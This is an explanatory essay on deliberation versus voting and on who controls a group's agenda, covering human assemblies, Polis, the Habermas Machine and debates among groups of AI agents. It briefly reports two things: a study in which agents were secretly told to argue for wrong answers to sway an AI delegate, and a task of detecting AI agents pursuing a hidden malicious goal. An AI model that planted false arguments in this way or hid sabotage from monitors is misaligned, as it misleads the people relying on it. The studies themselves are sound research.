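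Researchers usually give two reasons why discussion can move a like-minded group further towards its own side. One is that the group knows more arguments for that side. For example, six of eight forum members might each know a different argument for banning AI posts, while the other two each know a different one against. Once everyone has spoken, each member has heard six arguments for the ban and two against. They could all weigh these arguments fairly and still become more favourable to the ban, even if outsiders knew ten more arguments against it. The other reason is that people compare themselves with the group and adjust their views to fit in.

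America in One Room guarded against both. The organisers assigned people to groups at random, gave them balanced materials, and trained moderators to bring up arguments from each side. Participants gave their ratings in confidential questionnaires, so they never had to declare a final position in front of the others. Sunstein (2000), who did much to make group polarisation widely known, accepts that Fishkin's groups do not systematically polarise, and attributes this to the setting and the materials. The two sets of findings are therefore compatible, but they don't show which safeguard matters most, because the Dallas meeting differed from the Colorado ones in several ways.

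Most online communities are more like the like-minded groups in Boulder than the randomly assigned groups in Dallas. People join a forum for illustrators because they are illustrators, so an open discussion there of whether to ban AI images will probably strengthen whatever view the majority already held. If it does, a vote taken afterwards will show a larger majority than one taken before, and members may take this as a sign that the arguments were good.

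Polarised groups don't necessarily decide badly. Boulder's residents may have heard sound arguments that they had not considered. But on the factual parts of a dispute, such as how much the climate will warm, two groups that move away from each other can't both be getting closer to the truth.

### Accepting a result

An accurate decision is of little use if half the members ignore it. *The effects of direct voting and deliberation on legitimacy beliefs* (Persson, Esaiasson and Gilljam, 2012) reports a field experiment with 215 high school students that tested how direct voting and deliberation affected whether people regarded a decision as legitimate. *How a direct vote and public deliberation contribute to the legitimacy* (Šerek, Mužík and colleagues, 2021) lists it among several experiments in which a direct vote raised perceived legitimacy, especially the sense that the procedure was fair.

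Those experiments compared direct votes with decisions by representatives or experts, so they are good evidence that people like to have a vote, but weaker evidence that a vote does more for legitimacy than a discussion does. Šerek and colleagues tested both with 220 people who read short fictional accounts of political decisions. Direct votes and public deliberation each made a decision seem more legitimate. If that holds for real decisions, a community does not have to choose between them.

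People's acceptance of a decision may depend less on how it was made than on whether they got the outcome they wanted. In two survey experiments, Arnesen (2017, *Legitimacy from Decision-Making Influence and Outcome Favourability*) found that people considered a decision much more acceptable when it went their way. Studies of whether discussion helps a community hold together should therefore examine the people who lost.

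In June 2023, about 100 residents of the Canadian city of Longueuil heard experts, talked in small groups and then voted on four proposals about local elections, including compulsory voting and votes for permanent residents. The National Civic League's *Why Even the “Losers” Embraced the Outcome* reports that those on the losing side accepted the results. This is encouraging, but the assembly could only give advice, so the losing side had little at stake, and no similar group voted without discussion for comparison.

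Talking until everyone agrees can leave people less satisfied than a vote would. Kaesberg (2024), in *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations*, recounts a 1994 study of a citizens' task force on public housing, which used each method for a year. In the first year it decided by consensus, which took a long time, and some members said afterwards that they were unhappy with the outcome. In the second year it required a two-thirds vote, and members felt they had more influence. Then some of them began staying away on purpose to disrupt the votes, and the arrangement failed. This is a single case, and the members had already worked together for a year when they began voting, but it shows that each method gives people who expect to lose a different way to obstruct.

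### Five copies of one AI model

Groups of AI models are convenient to study because a researcher can run the same group thousands of times, with and without discussion. The results also matter directly to communities whose members send AI delegates to argue for them.

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) tested groups of five agents, all running on the same model, on seven sets of questions. These covered arithmetic, school mathematics, medicine, formal logic, the likely continuation of everyday scenes, common sense, and which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. In one condition, the agents answered separately and the majority answer won. In the others, they read each other's answers and revised their own for two, three or five rounds before the majority vote. The study also varied which agents' answers each agent could see.

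| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent alone | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Best debate format, followed by a vote | 73.8% | 69.9% |
| Vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |

Voting without debate gained 4.9 points over a single agent with the first model and 10.4 points with the second. The best debate formats gained 1.7 and 7.9 points. The debating agents also voted at the end, so talking first reduced the benefit of voting.

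With Qwen, voting's higher average comes entirely from arithmetic, where a vote without debate was right 99% of the time and the best-scoring debate format 76%. On the other six sets, voting averaged 73.2% and debate 73.4%. With Llama, voting still leads by about two points when arithmetic is excluded. A larger model, tested on two of the sets, did about equally well either way. A fair conclusion is that debate between copies rarely helps and sometimes does considerable harm.

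Choi and colleagues explain this with a model in which each agent's belief works like an urn of balls. Suppose an agent has three balls for the right answer and two for a wrong one. It draws a ball at random to decide what to say, so it gives the right answer 60% of the time. Then it looks at all five agents' answers, including its own, and adds one matching ball to its urn for each.

If every agent starts with the same urn, three of the five answers will be right on average. The agent's urn will then hold six balls out of ten for the right answer, still 60%. In any one debate, the agents may give five right answers, raising the share to 80%, or none, lowering it to 30%. But the expected share stays at 60% however long they talk. Mathematicians call a process like this a *martingale*.

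Voting, by contrast, improves on the individual agents without any discussion. If five agents are each right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 68% of the time. After one round of debate in the urn model, that figure drops to about 67%. Each agent is as accurate as before, but because they have all added the same balls, they are more likely to be wrong at the same time.

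In the urn model, an answer affects the others only by being counted. A right answer with a convincing proof adds one ball, and so does a wrong answer with a silly argument. Choi and colleagues' proof that debate is useless on average therefore assumes that the truth is no more persuasive than error, which advocates of deliberation deny.

The agents' average accuracy stayed roughly flat from round to round, as the theory predicts, so the assumption was roughly correct for these models. When Choi and colleagues changed the rules so that any agent that found the right answer had to keep it, average accuracy after five rounds rose from about 71% to 83% in one format. A real group couldn't adopt that rule without already knowing the answer, but the experiment shows how much a group could gain if its members gave up right answers less easily than wrong ones.

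### Three different models

Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026), in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, reach a much more favourable conclusion about discussion. They adapted the procedure that Navajas and colleagues had used with people. Three small models, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, first answered separately. They then exchanged short chat messages, averaging seven words, until they agreed or had used up ten rounds. Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues did this for four kinds of task:

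| Task | Material | Did the best single model beat the group? |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating the number of discs in a jar | 14 photographs | Yes, Google's |
| Judging research papers | 100 conference submissions, half of them rejected | Yes, Anthropic's |
| Detecting sabotage by an AI agent | 50 records of an agent's work, half with a hidden malicious goal | Unclear |
| Forecasting the 2026 football World Cup | 44 group winners and knockout matches | Yes, Google's |

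In all four, the answer a group agreed on was more accurate than the average of its members' first answers. On the jar photographs, the error fell by about 16% on the measure used. Letting the models see each other's numbers without talking also helped, but less, which suggests that the messages had some effect beyond the counting in Choi's urns. There was no statistically significant difference in accuracy between the World Cup forecasts and the prices on a betting market, which reflected far more recent information.

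Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues also tested groups of three copies of one model on the first two tasks. In these groups, discussion did not improve on averaging, as Choi and colleagues would predict. The disagreement between the two papers is therefore smaller than their titles suggest. Copies of one model tend to have the same knowledge and the same gaps, so discussion gives them less new information than it gives different models.

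Carro and colleagues found the same pattern when they replaced their human judges with AI models. Discussion raised the accuracy of mixed panels of seven from 58.3% to 64.3%. In panels of seven copies of one model, accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1%, which could be due to chance. Giving copies of one model different roles is a weaker substitute for using different models. When Choi and colleagues assigned agents roles such as doctor, psychologist or programmer, debate did slightly better than voting on medical questions but much worse on mathematics.

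This evidence for discussion has two limits. First, Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues compared discussion with averaging, and one wild guess can badly distort an average, whereas a majority vote between fixed options would outvote it. Second, in three of the four tasks, a community would have done better to listen to the best model and ignore the other two. Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues answer that nobody could have known in advance which model that would be, since Google's was the best at discs and football and the worst at detecting sabotage. That is a good answer for a community that faces many kinds of question, but one that votes on the same kind every week could record how well each model does and learn which is best.

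The kind of question may matter too. Kaesberg compared decision methods among agents built on the same family of models. Requiring agreement worked better on knowledge tests, and voting worked better on logic tests. Longer discussions reduced performance.

### Conformity and long arguments

AI agents often change their answers for reasons that have little to do with the arguments. In Carro's panels of three copies of a model, agents who were in the minority after reading the debate changed their answers during discussion 25.1% of the time, compared with 8.2% for agents in the majority. When the panel had to reach agreement, the rates were 53.8% for the minority and 5.1% for the majority.

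Giving way to the majority can do harm, because agents in the minority sometimes abandon correct answers more often than wrong ones. Carro and colleagues gave some agents true background beliefs and others false ones. In panels made up of copies of the same model, well-informed agents in the minority gave up a correct answer 25.8% of the time, while misinformed ones adopted the correct answer only 17.7% of the time. Forcing agreement did the most damage to panels with a well-informed majority, whose accuracy fell from 92.6% before discussion to 81.9% afterwards. The pattern reversed in mixed panels of seven, where misinformed agents in the minority corrected themselves 27.8% of the time and well-informed ones gave up a correct answer only 11.1% of the time.

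In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that consults five others and then decides alone, as an AI delegate might. They secretly told some of the five to argue for a particular wrong answer. Most models stayed fairly accurate when one or two agents did this, but their accuracy fell sharply when three did. When all five did, one model was right less than 10% of the time on questions it could often answer by itself.

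With a single liar in the group, accuracy also fell as the false argument grew from one sentence to three paragraphs. Liars did more damage when they ran on a more capable model. The models tested were small or older, and current ones may resist better. However, Ko and colleagues found a similar weakness when they used a reasoning model, which works through a problem before it answers.

Machine-written arguments, which cost almost nothing to produce, could therefore sway a community's AI delegates as well as exhaust its human chairs. Delegates that answered before reading anyone else's argument would be much harder to influence this way. But they would also learn nothing from each other, so a sensible design might record their first answers, let them discuss, and ask a person to review any answer that changed.

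### From AI agents to people

Some of these results match how people behave, which matters to anyone tempted to use AI groups as inexpensive stand-ins for human ones. Both kinds of group gain most from combining answers whose errors differ, and members of both conform to the majority. Ko and colleagues modelled their experiment on Solomon Asch's work in the 1950s, in which people often went along with a majority that was plainly wrong.

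AI groups reached full agreement more often than the human groups they copied. Shao built an AI copy of each of the 100 human groups that had discussed the card puzzle. Each person was represented by one agent, which started from that person's own first answer. To make the comparison fair, Shao looked at the 45 groups in which every human had spoken. Everyone ended on the same answer in 51.1% of the human groups, 85.2% of their AI copies, and 95.6% of the copies when the model reasoned at length before answering.

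The agents' agreement also didn't mean they were right. When Shao replaced the letters and numbers with words such as "maple" and "lantern", so that the model could not recall the famous solution, 74% of the reasoning groups agreed on a wrong answer. The reasoning agents reached the same answer 91% of the time even when they could not see each other's messages, so much of what looked like persuasion was probably one model producing its usual answer several times. A platform that simulated its members to predict whether they could agree would greatly overestimate their chances.

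Choi's theorem does not apply directly to human discussion either. If human discussion were a martingale, the people in Navajas's audience would have been no more accurate, on average, after talking for a minute, but their individual errors fell by 31%. Discussion left the accuracy of Carro's participants almost unchanged, much as the theorem predicts. Discussion improves accuracy when someone in the group knows something useful or can show why an answer must be wrong, but not when everyone has read the same text and nobody can demonstrate the answer.

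AI tools could make human groups more like the urns. Two people are never copies of each other, as two agents can be, but if a hundred members read the same AI summary and ask the same chatbot what to think of it, their mistakes will be more alike and they will be less able to correct each other. A community that wants to benefit from discussion should therefore protect the differences between its members' views. Members could write down a first view before they see a summary, talk in several small mixed groups instead of one long thread, and then vote in private. Navajas's results support the separate groups and private answers. America in One Room supports mixing people who disagree, which is possible only if some members still hold different views.

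On questions of taste, or when everyone has heard all the arguments after months of debate, another round of discussion is hard to justify on grounds of accuracy. Debian's developers might have voted just as well in August without the third week of debate. But skipping it would have denied them a chance to object that the list was missing an option, which almost none of these experiments allowed. The organisers had written the question, and usually the possible answers, before anyone spoke, and participants could only choose a card, a number or a rating.

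## Whether discussion limits control of the agenda or hides it

Some advocates of deliberation believe discussion weakens an agenda setter even when members can't add their own options. Some setters rely on majority cycles, which may disappear if members come to agree on what a dispute is about, even while they disagree about the answer.

### Preferences on a line

A Deliberative Poll in New Haven, Connecticut, asked people to rank three futures for the regional airport: no passenger flights, the present service, or more flights. These options form a natural line from fewest flights to most. A person's ranking is *single-peaked* on that line if she has a favourite and likes the other options less the further they lie from it in either direction. Someone who most wants more flights would put the present service second and no passenger flights last. Someone who thinks the airport should either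 add flights or end passenger service would put the present service last, so her ranking isn't single-peaked.

If everyone's ranking is single-peaked on the same line, there can be no majority cycle. With three options, for example, a cycle needs each option to be somebody's last choice, and the middle one is nobody's. With an odd number of members, the median member's favourite beats every other option, so the order of voting matters much less.

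List, Luskin and colleagues (2013), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, tested whether discussion brings rankings closer to this pattern. They used nine Deliberative Polls, whose participants had ranked options on 13 issues before and after the event. For each issue, they found the line that fitted the most participants' rankings and recorded the share of participants it fitted. With three options and no ties, this share is always at least two thirds, because each ranking fits two of the three possible lines.

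| Issues | Number | Average share before | Average share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little discussed in public, such as how Texas should get its electricity | 7 | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| Somewhat familiar, such as the broad goals of electricity policy | 3 | 0.31 | 0.42 |
| Widely discussed, such as the British monarchy | 3 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

The largest rise, from 0.52 to 0.80, was on whether the towns around New Haven should share property-tax revenue. Half the participants in that poll discussed taxes first, and the other half discussed the airport first. In both groups, most or all of the rise on taxes came during the part of the weekend when they discussed taxes, which is good evidence that the discussion caused it. Across the polls, the rise averaged 0.147 among participants who ended up knowing more about the issue and 0.052 among the rest.

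Agreement on participants' first choices fell slightly on average and rose on only four of the 13 issues. Their disagreement mostly became clearer, which is an achievement, and a vote can settle a disagreement of that kind.

Discussion protects against an agenda setter less than it seems to. All 13 issues had a Condorcet winner before the participants met, so the discussions had no cycles to remove. They made cycles less likely to arise under other circumstances, but cycles seem to be rare anyway. On the three issues that the public had already argued about at length, the discussions had this effect only among the better-informed participants.

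### Choosing the line

List and colleagues describe how a group might come to arrange its options along the same line. Members discussing energy may realise that coal is cheap but dirty, wind is clean but expensive, and gas is in between. They then place the options on a line from cheap to clean, and each member finds her own position on it.

Someone who writes the briefing for that discussion could choose a different line. Suppose that four of nine members most want coal, four most want wind and one most wants gas:

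| What the briefing emphasises | Order of the options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cost against pollution | Coal, gas, wind | Gas beats coal 5–4 and wind 5–4 |
| Reliance on imported fuel, where the gas is imported and a local mine supplies some of the coal | Wind, coal, gas | Coal beats wind 5–4 and gas 8–1 |

Each member's first choice is the same in both rows, and neither row contains a cycle. The briefing has changed only members' second choices, which determine which option looks like the compromise. A briefing wouldn't have such a clear effect on real members, because they bring their own ideas of what an issue is about. But the line that fitted the most participants did change during the polls on eight of the 13 issues. List and colleagues did not test whether the briefing materials contributed to these changes.

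Single-peaked preferences do not protect against a missing option. The forum that accepted a budget of 79 because nobody else could propose 50 had perfectly single-peaked preferences. Deliberative Polls can leave options out too. Texas electricity companies commissioned six of the nine polls, and participants in those six ranked conservation, fossil fuels, renewables and, in most cases, buying power from elsewhere. No list included a new nuclear plant. The British poll asked people to rank three possible changes to the monarchy, so they could not rank leaving it unchanged.

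None of this suggests bad faith, and careful organisers try to share out the job of writing the list. For a Deliberative Poll on reforming democracy, James Fishkin and his colleagues had a panel of liberal and conservative political scientists compile the proposals, one of which was deliberative polling itself, according to Democracy Journal's *Can We Deliberate Please*. A balanced panel protects better against a partisan list than against the assumptions that political scientists share.

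### From topic to vote in Snohomish County

Members of a *citizens' assembly* write proposals themselves, which should make it harder to leave an option out. Snohomish County, north of Seattle, held one in May and June 2026 on its government's use of AI. Local reporters covered it in enough detail to show who controlled each stage.

Two county councillors, Nate Nehring and Jared Mead, suggested the topic, and the council voted 3–1 in July 2025 to hold the assembly. In an interview for The Herald's *Help the county write rules for AI's robots* (2026), Nehring called AI a pressing subject but said "maybe it's a less polarizing issue to talk about". This preference for a safe issue resembles what Bachrach and Baratz described. Choosing a safe issue is also a sensible way to try out an unfamiliar process.

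The organisers then needed a *remit*, the specific question that an assembly must answer. The National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly* gives the remit as how the county should use AI "to make services more effective and efficient". (The League's Civic Genius programme ran the assembly.) That wording leaves out whether the county should use AI at all, and some members arrived thinking it should not. One said afterwards that she had hoped to stop everything but now understood that this was "completely not an option". She also said that the discussions had helped her understand why other people use AI. An observer can't easily tell how far she had changed her mind and how far she had accepted the question as given.

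A remit can allow an assembly to reject the idea it is asked to consider. The City of Boulder asked its first assembly to recommend whether to pursue "15-minute neighbourhoods", where daily needs are close to home, and to explain why if the answer was no.

The organisers mailed 15,000 letters and drew a representative sample of members from those who responded. The assembly began with 40 people, according to the National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI*, but reporters counted 29. Members heard from law and technology professors, AI company leaders and a former prime minister of Norway. KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026) reports that they did not hear from anyone who worked for the county. Nehring had recommended sending IT staff, but the county executive's office kept them away to protect the assembly's independence. Members had a list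 of the county's AI tools, including one that helps emergency operators decide what to ask callers, but they could not question anyone from the county about it. Keeping officials away may well prevent them from steering an assembly, but it also makes it harder for members to find out which problems they should be writing rules for.

The sharpest dispute was over the environment. One member complained that whenever someone raised the effects of data centres, facilitators steered the group back to the subject. In *Citizens work together to come up with their county's AI policies* (Sanford, 2026), Jillian Youngblood, who directs Civic Genius, says the organisers had to keep the group focused on the question the council wanted answered and concentrate on what the county directly controls. The second reason is weak, because the county has some control over data centres. *Snohomish County Council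 approves emergency data center moratorium* (Richmond, 2026) reports that the council paused their development that June for at least six months.

A few members wrote environmental recommendations in their own time. After some discussion, the facilitators put these in a separate appendix to the final report. Discussion did limit the organisers' control, since members noticed a gap, objected to it and got their text to the council. But an appendix is a weaker position than a place among the recommendations, and getting the text there depended on members who were willing to work unpaid.

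Members had a good deal of freedom within the remit. Youngblood told The Herald that they "start with a blank page". Members put ideas on the classroom walls, where others could attach comments. One group proposed that the county stop using any AI system with an error rate above 15%, and others preferred 5%. On the last day, members voted anonymously on each recommendation separately, so nobody could get an unpopular idea passed by attaching it to a popular one.

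Each recommendation needed 80% support to pass, and 35 of more than 50 did, including a human oversight board for the county's AI systems and a rule that humans make final decisions. A proposal that the county should use AI as a tool for employees and not to replace whole departments or types of job got 79%. If all 29 members voted, it got 23 votes and needed 24.

A high threshold gives the council a list that nearly everyone in the room supports. It also favours the default, because six members could block anything the other 23 wanted. The organisers softened this by putting proposals with between 50% and 80% approval in a separate list, described as having "broad support", but a councillor who reads only the main list will not see the proposal on jobs.

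The assembly could put proposals before the council but had no vote on what became law. Richmond (2026) reports in *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly's work on AI* that the council formally recognized the work in July. Mead had already said that the council probably couldn't adopt all the recommendations, though he would be disappointed if it filed them away.

### How Polis chooses what people see

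Polis lets thousands of people propose statements without meeting, and its makers want it to move power over the agenda from the people who run a consultation to the people who take part in it. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, explain how it works:

1. Organisers write a prompt and usually enter some *seed statements*, which give the first participants something to vote on.
2. Participants vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on one statement at a time, and can add short statements of their own.
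3. Moderators remove statements, or approve each one before anyone else sees it.
4. A formula sets the chance that a participant sees each statement next.
5. Software sorts participants into groups with similar votes and reports which statements divide the groups and which unite them.

People infer from the prompt what kind of answer to give. Small and colleagues advise against leading questions such as "Should we ban all guns?" and, when participants know the context, recommend something as broad as "What problems are you facing?"

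Few participants use their right to propose statements. In 2015 Taiwan used Polis to discuss how to regulate Uber, the ride-hailing company. Close to 2,000 people took part, and about 100 of them wrote all of the nearly 200 statements. Moderators removed those that were unclear, irrelevant or repetitive, which left 98. At the time, Polis had no formula for choosing which statement to show, so a long list wasted people's time. Small and colleagues say they would now advise lighter moderation.

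Wording also affected the result. Opponents of Uber rejected the statement that taxi drivers have bad manners but accepted that taxi services could improve. Small and colleagues reasonably present this as an advantage over a fixed survey, which might have asked only about manners. But a moderator who treats two such statements as duplicates and keeps the ruder one can make groups look divided on a point where they agree.

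The formula gives each statement a priority:

Priority = [A × (1 − P) × (1 + E) × (1 + 2^(3 − N/5))]²

*N* is the number of votes on the statement so far. *A* is the estimated chance that a participant will agree with it, calculated as the number of "agree" votes plus one, divided by *N* + 2. *P* is the same estimate for "pass". *E* is larger for statements that help separate people with different opinions. The last factor starts at 9 for a new statement and falls towards 1 as votes come in. A statement with twice the priority of another is twice as likely to come up next.

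To see what agreement alone does, set *E* to zero:

| Statement | Priority |
|---|---|
| New, with no votes | 5.06 |
| 80 agree, 10 disagree, 10 pass | 0.50 |
| The same statement with "not" added: 10 agree, 80 disagree, 10 pass | 0.009 |

The new statement is ten times as likely to come up as the popular one, which gives latecomers a fair start. But the popular statement is 54 times as likely to come up as its opposite, although both sets of votes show the same opinion. Members will therefore learn less about what their community rejects than about what it accepts. A high *E* can partly make up for this when a statement divides people.

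Luck also affects which statements people see. If two otherwise equal statements have five votes each and no passes, one with four votes in favour is now about six times as likely to come up as one with four against. If the first people to arrive all come from one faction's mailing list, their votes will influence what everyone else sees for a while. Small and colleagues acknowledge that results are sensitive to when people arrive, and that early statements collect more votes. They proposed emails to bring early participants back when new statements appear.

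### How Polis finds groups

Sorting people into groups is meant to protect minorities, but it depends on several technical choices. Polis first drops anyone who has voted fewer than seven times and fills in each person's missing votes with the average vote on that statement. It then compresses the votes into a two-dimensional map, placing people who vote alike close together, and divides the map into two to five groups, choosing the number that gives the clearest separation between groups.

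In the Uber discussion, the two dimensions captured about 28% of the variation in people's votes. The first separated Uber's supporters from its opponents, which was the main division. Someone whose most important disagreement lay in the remaining 72% would have been grouped with people who opposed her on it.

Polis uses the groups in a *bridging rule*, a scoring rule that favours items approved by people who usually disagree. To score a statement, it estimates the share of each group that agrees and multiplies the shares. A statement with 90% support in one group and 20% in the other scores only 0.18.

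Suppose a forum has 1,000 members in two groups of 500, and 100 disabled members, all in the second group, object to a new design that everyone else likes. The design scores 1 × 0.8 = 0.8, which looks like broad consensus. If the software had put those 100 members in their own group, the score would have been close to zero. The rule protects a minority only if its members vote differently from the rest of their group on enough other statements for the software to separate them.

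An outsider may also have trouble checking the groups. *It Takes Three to Converse* (2026), a study of 119 Polis conversations, explains that each calculation starts from the result of the previous one, and that a moderator's decision takes effect only at the next calculation. The study also warns that getting the same groups from different random starting points is not the same as reproducing them from the exported data. A community that published every vote might still be unable to show exactly how Polis arrived at its groups.

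Small and colleagues, the makers of Polis, admit that moderation can introduce bias and that the system relies on "benevolent moderators", so they recommend training. They have considered letting participants moderate, but worry that factions would use this to silence each other. The Computational Democracy Project also concedes in *Criticisms of the Methodology* that participants may see results while they are still voting, which makes it harder to know whether Polis is measuring opinion or helping to form it.

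Polis gives participants more influence over the agenda than an ordinary survey, because they can add statements that the organisers didn't think of. But participants can't reply to one another, so someone who thinks the whole question is wrong can only submit another statement and hope the moderators accept it.

### A constitution for a chatbot

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, used Polis to let the public write rules for an AI model. Anthropic trains its models partly on a written list of principles, which it calls a constitution, and its own employees had written the existing one. The two organisations published an unusually full record of their decisions, so it is possible to follow the agenda from start to finish. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, give most of the numbers:

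| Stage | What the organisers did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Chose a sample of US adults by age, gender, income and region, and screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI | 1,002 people |
| Seed statements | Wrote 21, seven of them based on Anthropic's constitution | |
| Public input | Let people add statements after voting on 30, or on all of them if there were fewer | 1,127 statements, 38,252 votes |
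| Moderation | Removed duplicate, hateful, irrelevant, confused or unworkable statements and reworded others | 275 statements |
| Selection | Kept the statements with the highest bridging scores until they had as many ideas as Anthropic's constitution | 95 ideas, with a cut-off score of 0.723 |
| Rewriting | Merged similar statements and put them into the form that training required | The public constitution |

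The organisers used screening and seed statements because people in pilot runs without them had been confused and had written things unrelated to AI. Huang and colleagues think the seeds are unlikely to have changed the result much, since 275 statements remained and only the first few voters were likely to see many seeds.

That is probably true of most individual seeds, but in the pilots, having examples changed what people wrote. The first participants also had to vote on all 21 seeds before they could write anything. At least one seed, "The AI should not say racist or sexist things", entered the final constitution almost word for word. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* lists it among the public statements merged into a principle. The public might well have written it anyway, but labelling each principle with its origin would have let readers judge.

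The Collective Intelligence Project moderated the list of statements alone, using criteria set in advance, and cut it by three quarters. It removed a statement that the AI should report illegal activity, because training the model on different principles still wouldn't have enabled it to report anything. Judgements like this go out of date quickly. AI agents can now send messages, so the public's view on reporting would be useful.

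The public had less influence on the cut-off than on any other step. Huang and colleagues wanted the new constitution to be about as long as the old one, because they knew training worked with a document of that size. With two opinion groups, a score of 0.723 requires about 85% agreement in each. If Polis had found three groups, the same score would have required about 90%.

The bridging rule kept the clearest conflict of values out of the constitution. Under one proposed statement, the AI would put the common good before individual preferences or rights, and under another it would put individual liberty before collective welfare. Neither had enough support in both groups to be included. Leaving both out may be the fairest choice available, but a chatbot still has to answer questions on which the two principles conflict, such as those about taxes or vaccination, and its other training will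 influence its answers.

The exercise did affect the model. The public's constitution and Anthropic's overlapped by about half, and the public's put more weight on impartiality and accessibility. In tests, the model trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's, and it did equally well in language and mathematics. We can't tell from these tests how well the model represented the public, because Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of whether a model follows its principles.

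Later exercises have reached more countries without giving the public full control of the agenda. The Collective Intelligence Project then ran Global Dialogues, a series of online consultations about AI with people around the world. In 2025 OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in various countries to rank responses from its models, compared their views with its written rules for model behaviour, and changed some of those rules. Participants could explain their rankings, but OpenAI chose the situations they judged and decided which changes to adopt.

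### Twenty thousand proposals in Madrid

Decide Madrid removed most of the gatekeepers. From 2015, any resident could post a proposal on the city's platform, where others could discuss it and add their support. The city would put a proposal to a public vote if 1% of residents aged 16 or over, about 27,000 people, supported it within a year.

Residents posted more than 20,000 proposals in the first few years, and only two reached a vote. One was for a single ticket for all public transport, and the other was a plan to make the city environmentally sustainable. Voters approved both by large majorities in February 2017.

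The high threshold and the number of proposals explain much of this. For one proposal in a hundred to succeed, 200 proposals would have needed 27,000 supporters each, or 5.4 million clicks of support in total. That is about two clicks for every eligible resident, including those who had never heard of the platform, and every click would have had to go to the same 200 proposals. Support was instead spread over thousands of pages, so proposals failed whether they were good or bad. A lower threshold would have let more through, but voters would then have had a longer ballot to read.

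The other proposals expired without any official having to reject them, and residents could not tell from the result whether people had disliked an idea or never seen it. The city could not introduce even the single ticket on its own, however much support the proposal had on the platform, because a regional authority runs Madrid's transport fares.

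## What happens when AI drafts the options and people or their agents choose

Madrid's residents wrote more proposals than anyone could read. An AI system can read everything people write and draft a few options for the whole group. This gives it some of the agenda setter's power, and the usual reassurance is that people still choose. In 1656 the English political writer James Harrington made a similar argument for having one assembly draft laws and another vote on them. He gave the example of two girls sharing a cake. One cuts it and the other picks first, so the girl who cuts has a reason to cut evenly.

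The comparison is less comforting when AI does the cutting. A girl who cuts unevenly gets the smaller piece, but a system that drafts a poor list loses nothing. The girl who chooses can also see the whole cake, whereas members see only the options that reach them. Three existing systems divide the two jobs differently:

| System | Who writes the options? | Who chooses among them? |
|---|---|---|
| Habermas Machine | A language model | First a second model that predicts people's votes, then the people |
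| Community Notes on X | Human volunteers and AI writers | Human volunteers |
| Habermolt | Members' AI agents | The same agents |

### How the Habermas Machine works

Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine drafts *candidate statements*, texts that compete to become a group's stated position. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, describe how it handles a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16:

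1. About five people each spend five minutes writing down their opinion in private.
2. A language model reads the opinions and writes 16 candidate statements.
3. A second, smaller model predicts how each person would rank the 16, judging from that person's opinion.
4. The system combines the predicted rankings by the Schulze method and keeps the winner. It runs this simulated election several times to produce several statements.
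5. The participants rank these statements themselves, and the Schulze method picks the group's favourite.
6. Each participant privately writes a critique of the favourite. The system drafts revised statements from the opinions, the critiques and the first winner, and the participants rank those too.
7. The participants say whether they prefer the first winner or the revised one.

All this takes about 15 minutes, and the participants never talk to each other.

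Debian uses a modified form of the Schulze method, which compares options in pairs and, if the majorities form a cycle, discards the weakest defeat. If seven people vote and A beats B 5–2, B beats C 5–2, and C beats A 4–3, the method discards A's defeat by C, and A wins.

The method also handles near-duplicates well, which language models produce easily. Suppose three people in a group of five support a compromise and the model writes it in three slightly different ways. If each supporter has a different favourite version, a rival statement with two supporters wins a count of first choices, but every version of the compromise beats the rival 3–2 in pairwise comparisons.

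This keeps a good statement from losing because there are copies of it among the candidates, but it can't supply a statement that is missing. In a 2026 follow-up, Tessler and colleagues concede that the system did nothing to ensure varied candidates except check for exact repeats. They also report that the simulated election contributed more to people's approval than any other part of the system. Participants therefore vote only after a model has made the most important selection by voting on their behalf. If that model misreads people who write in non-standard English, for example, it will cast the wrong votes for them. Tessler and colleagues suggest showing participants the model's predictions so that they can correct them.

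AI also helped choose the topics. The researchers wrote 175 example questions, used a language model to generate 10,000 questions from them, and then removed unsuitable ones. Participants could answer these questions but not replace them.

### How participants judged the drafts

Of the 5,734 people in the experiments, 439 took part in a comparison between the machine and human mediators, in 75 groups of about six. The researchers chose one member of each group at random to mediate, trained them, and offered them a bonus for every statement that the group liked best. The other members preferred the machine's statement in 56% of comparisons and the human's in 44%.

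This is a modest lead over amateurs. The machine's statements were also longer, averaging 126 words to the mediators' 105, but participants still agreed with them more strongly after Tessler and colleagues adjusted for length. Outside judges found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but saw no clear difference in how fairly the two kinds of statement summarised the group's opinions or whether they included the minority's view. The machine had a larger advantage in speed, taking seconds while the human mediators took several minutes.

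The comparison with humans left out the critique stage. In three other sets of groups, participants preferred the statement revised after critiques to the first one 64% to 68% of the time. To test whether people simply liked whatever they saw last, Tessler and colleagues ran another experiment in which some of the revised statements ignored the critiques. Participants ranked the statements that used the critiques higher.

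Critiques also helped minorities by moving the group statements towards their views. Tessler and colleagues used software to place every opinion and statement on a line from "disagree" to "agree". They then estimated how much weight each statement gave to the minority's position, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average, and the first statements gave them a weight of 0.29. After the critiques, the weight rose to 0.36. But this measures only which side a statement leans towards, and a statement could lean towards the minority while leaving out the minority's best argument.

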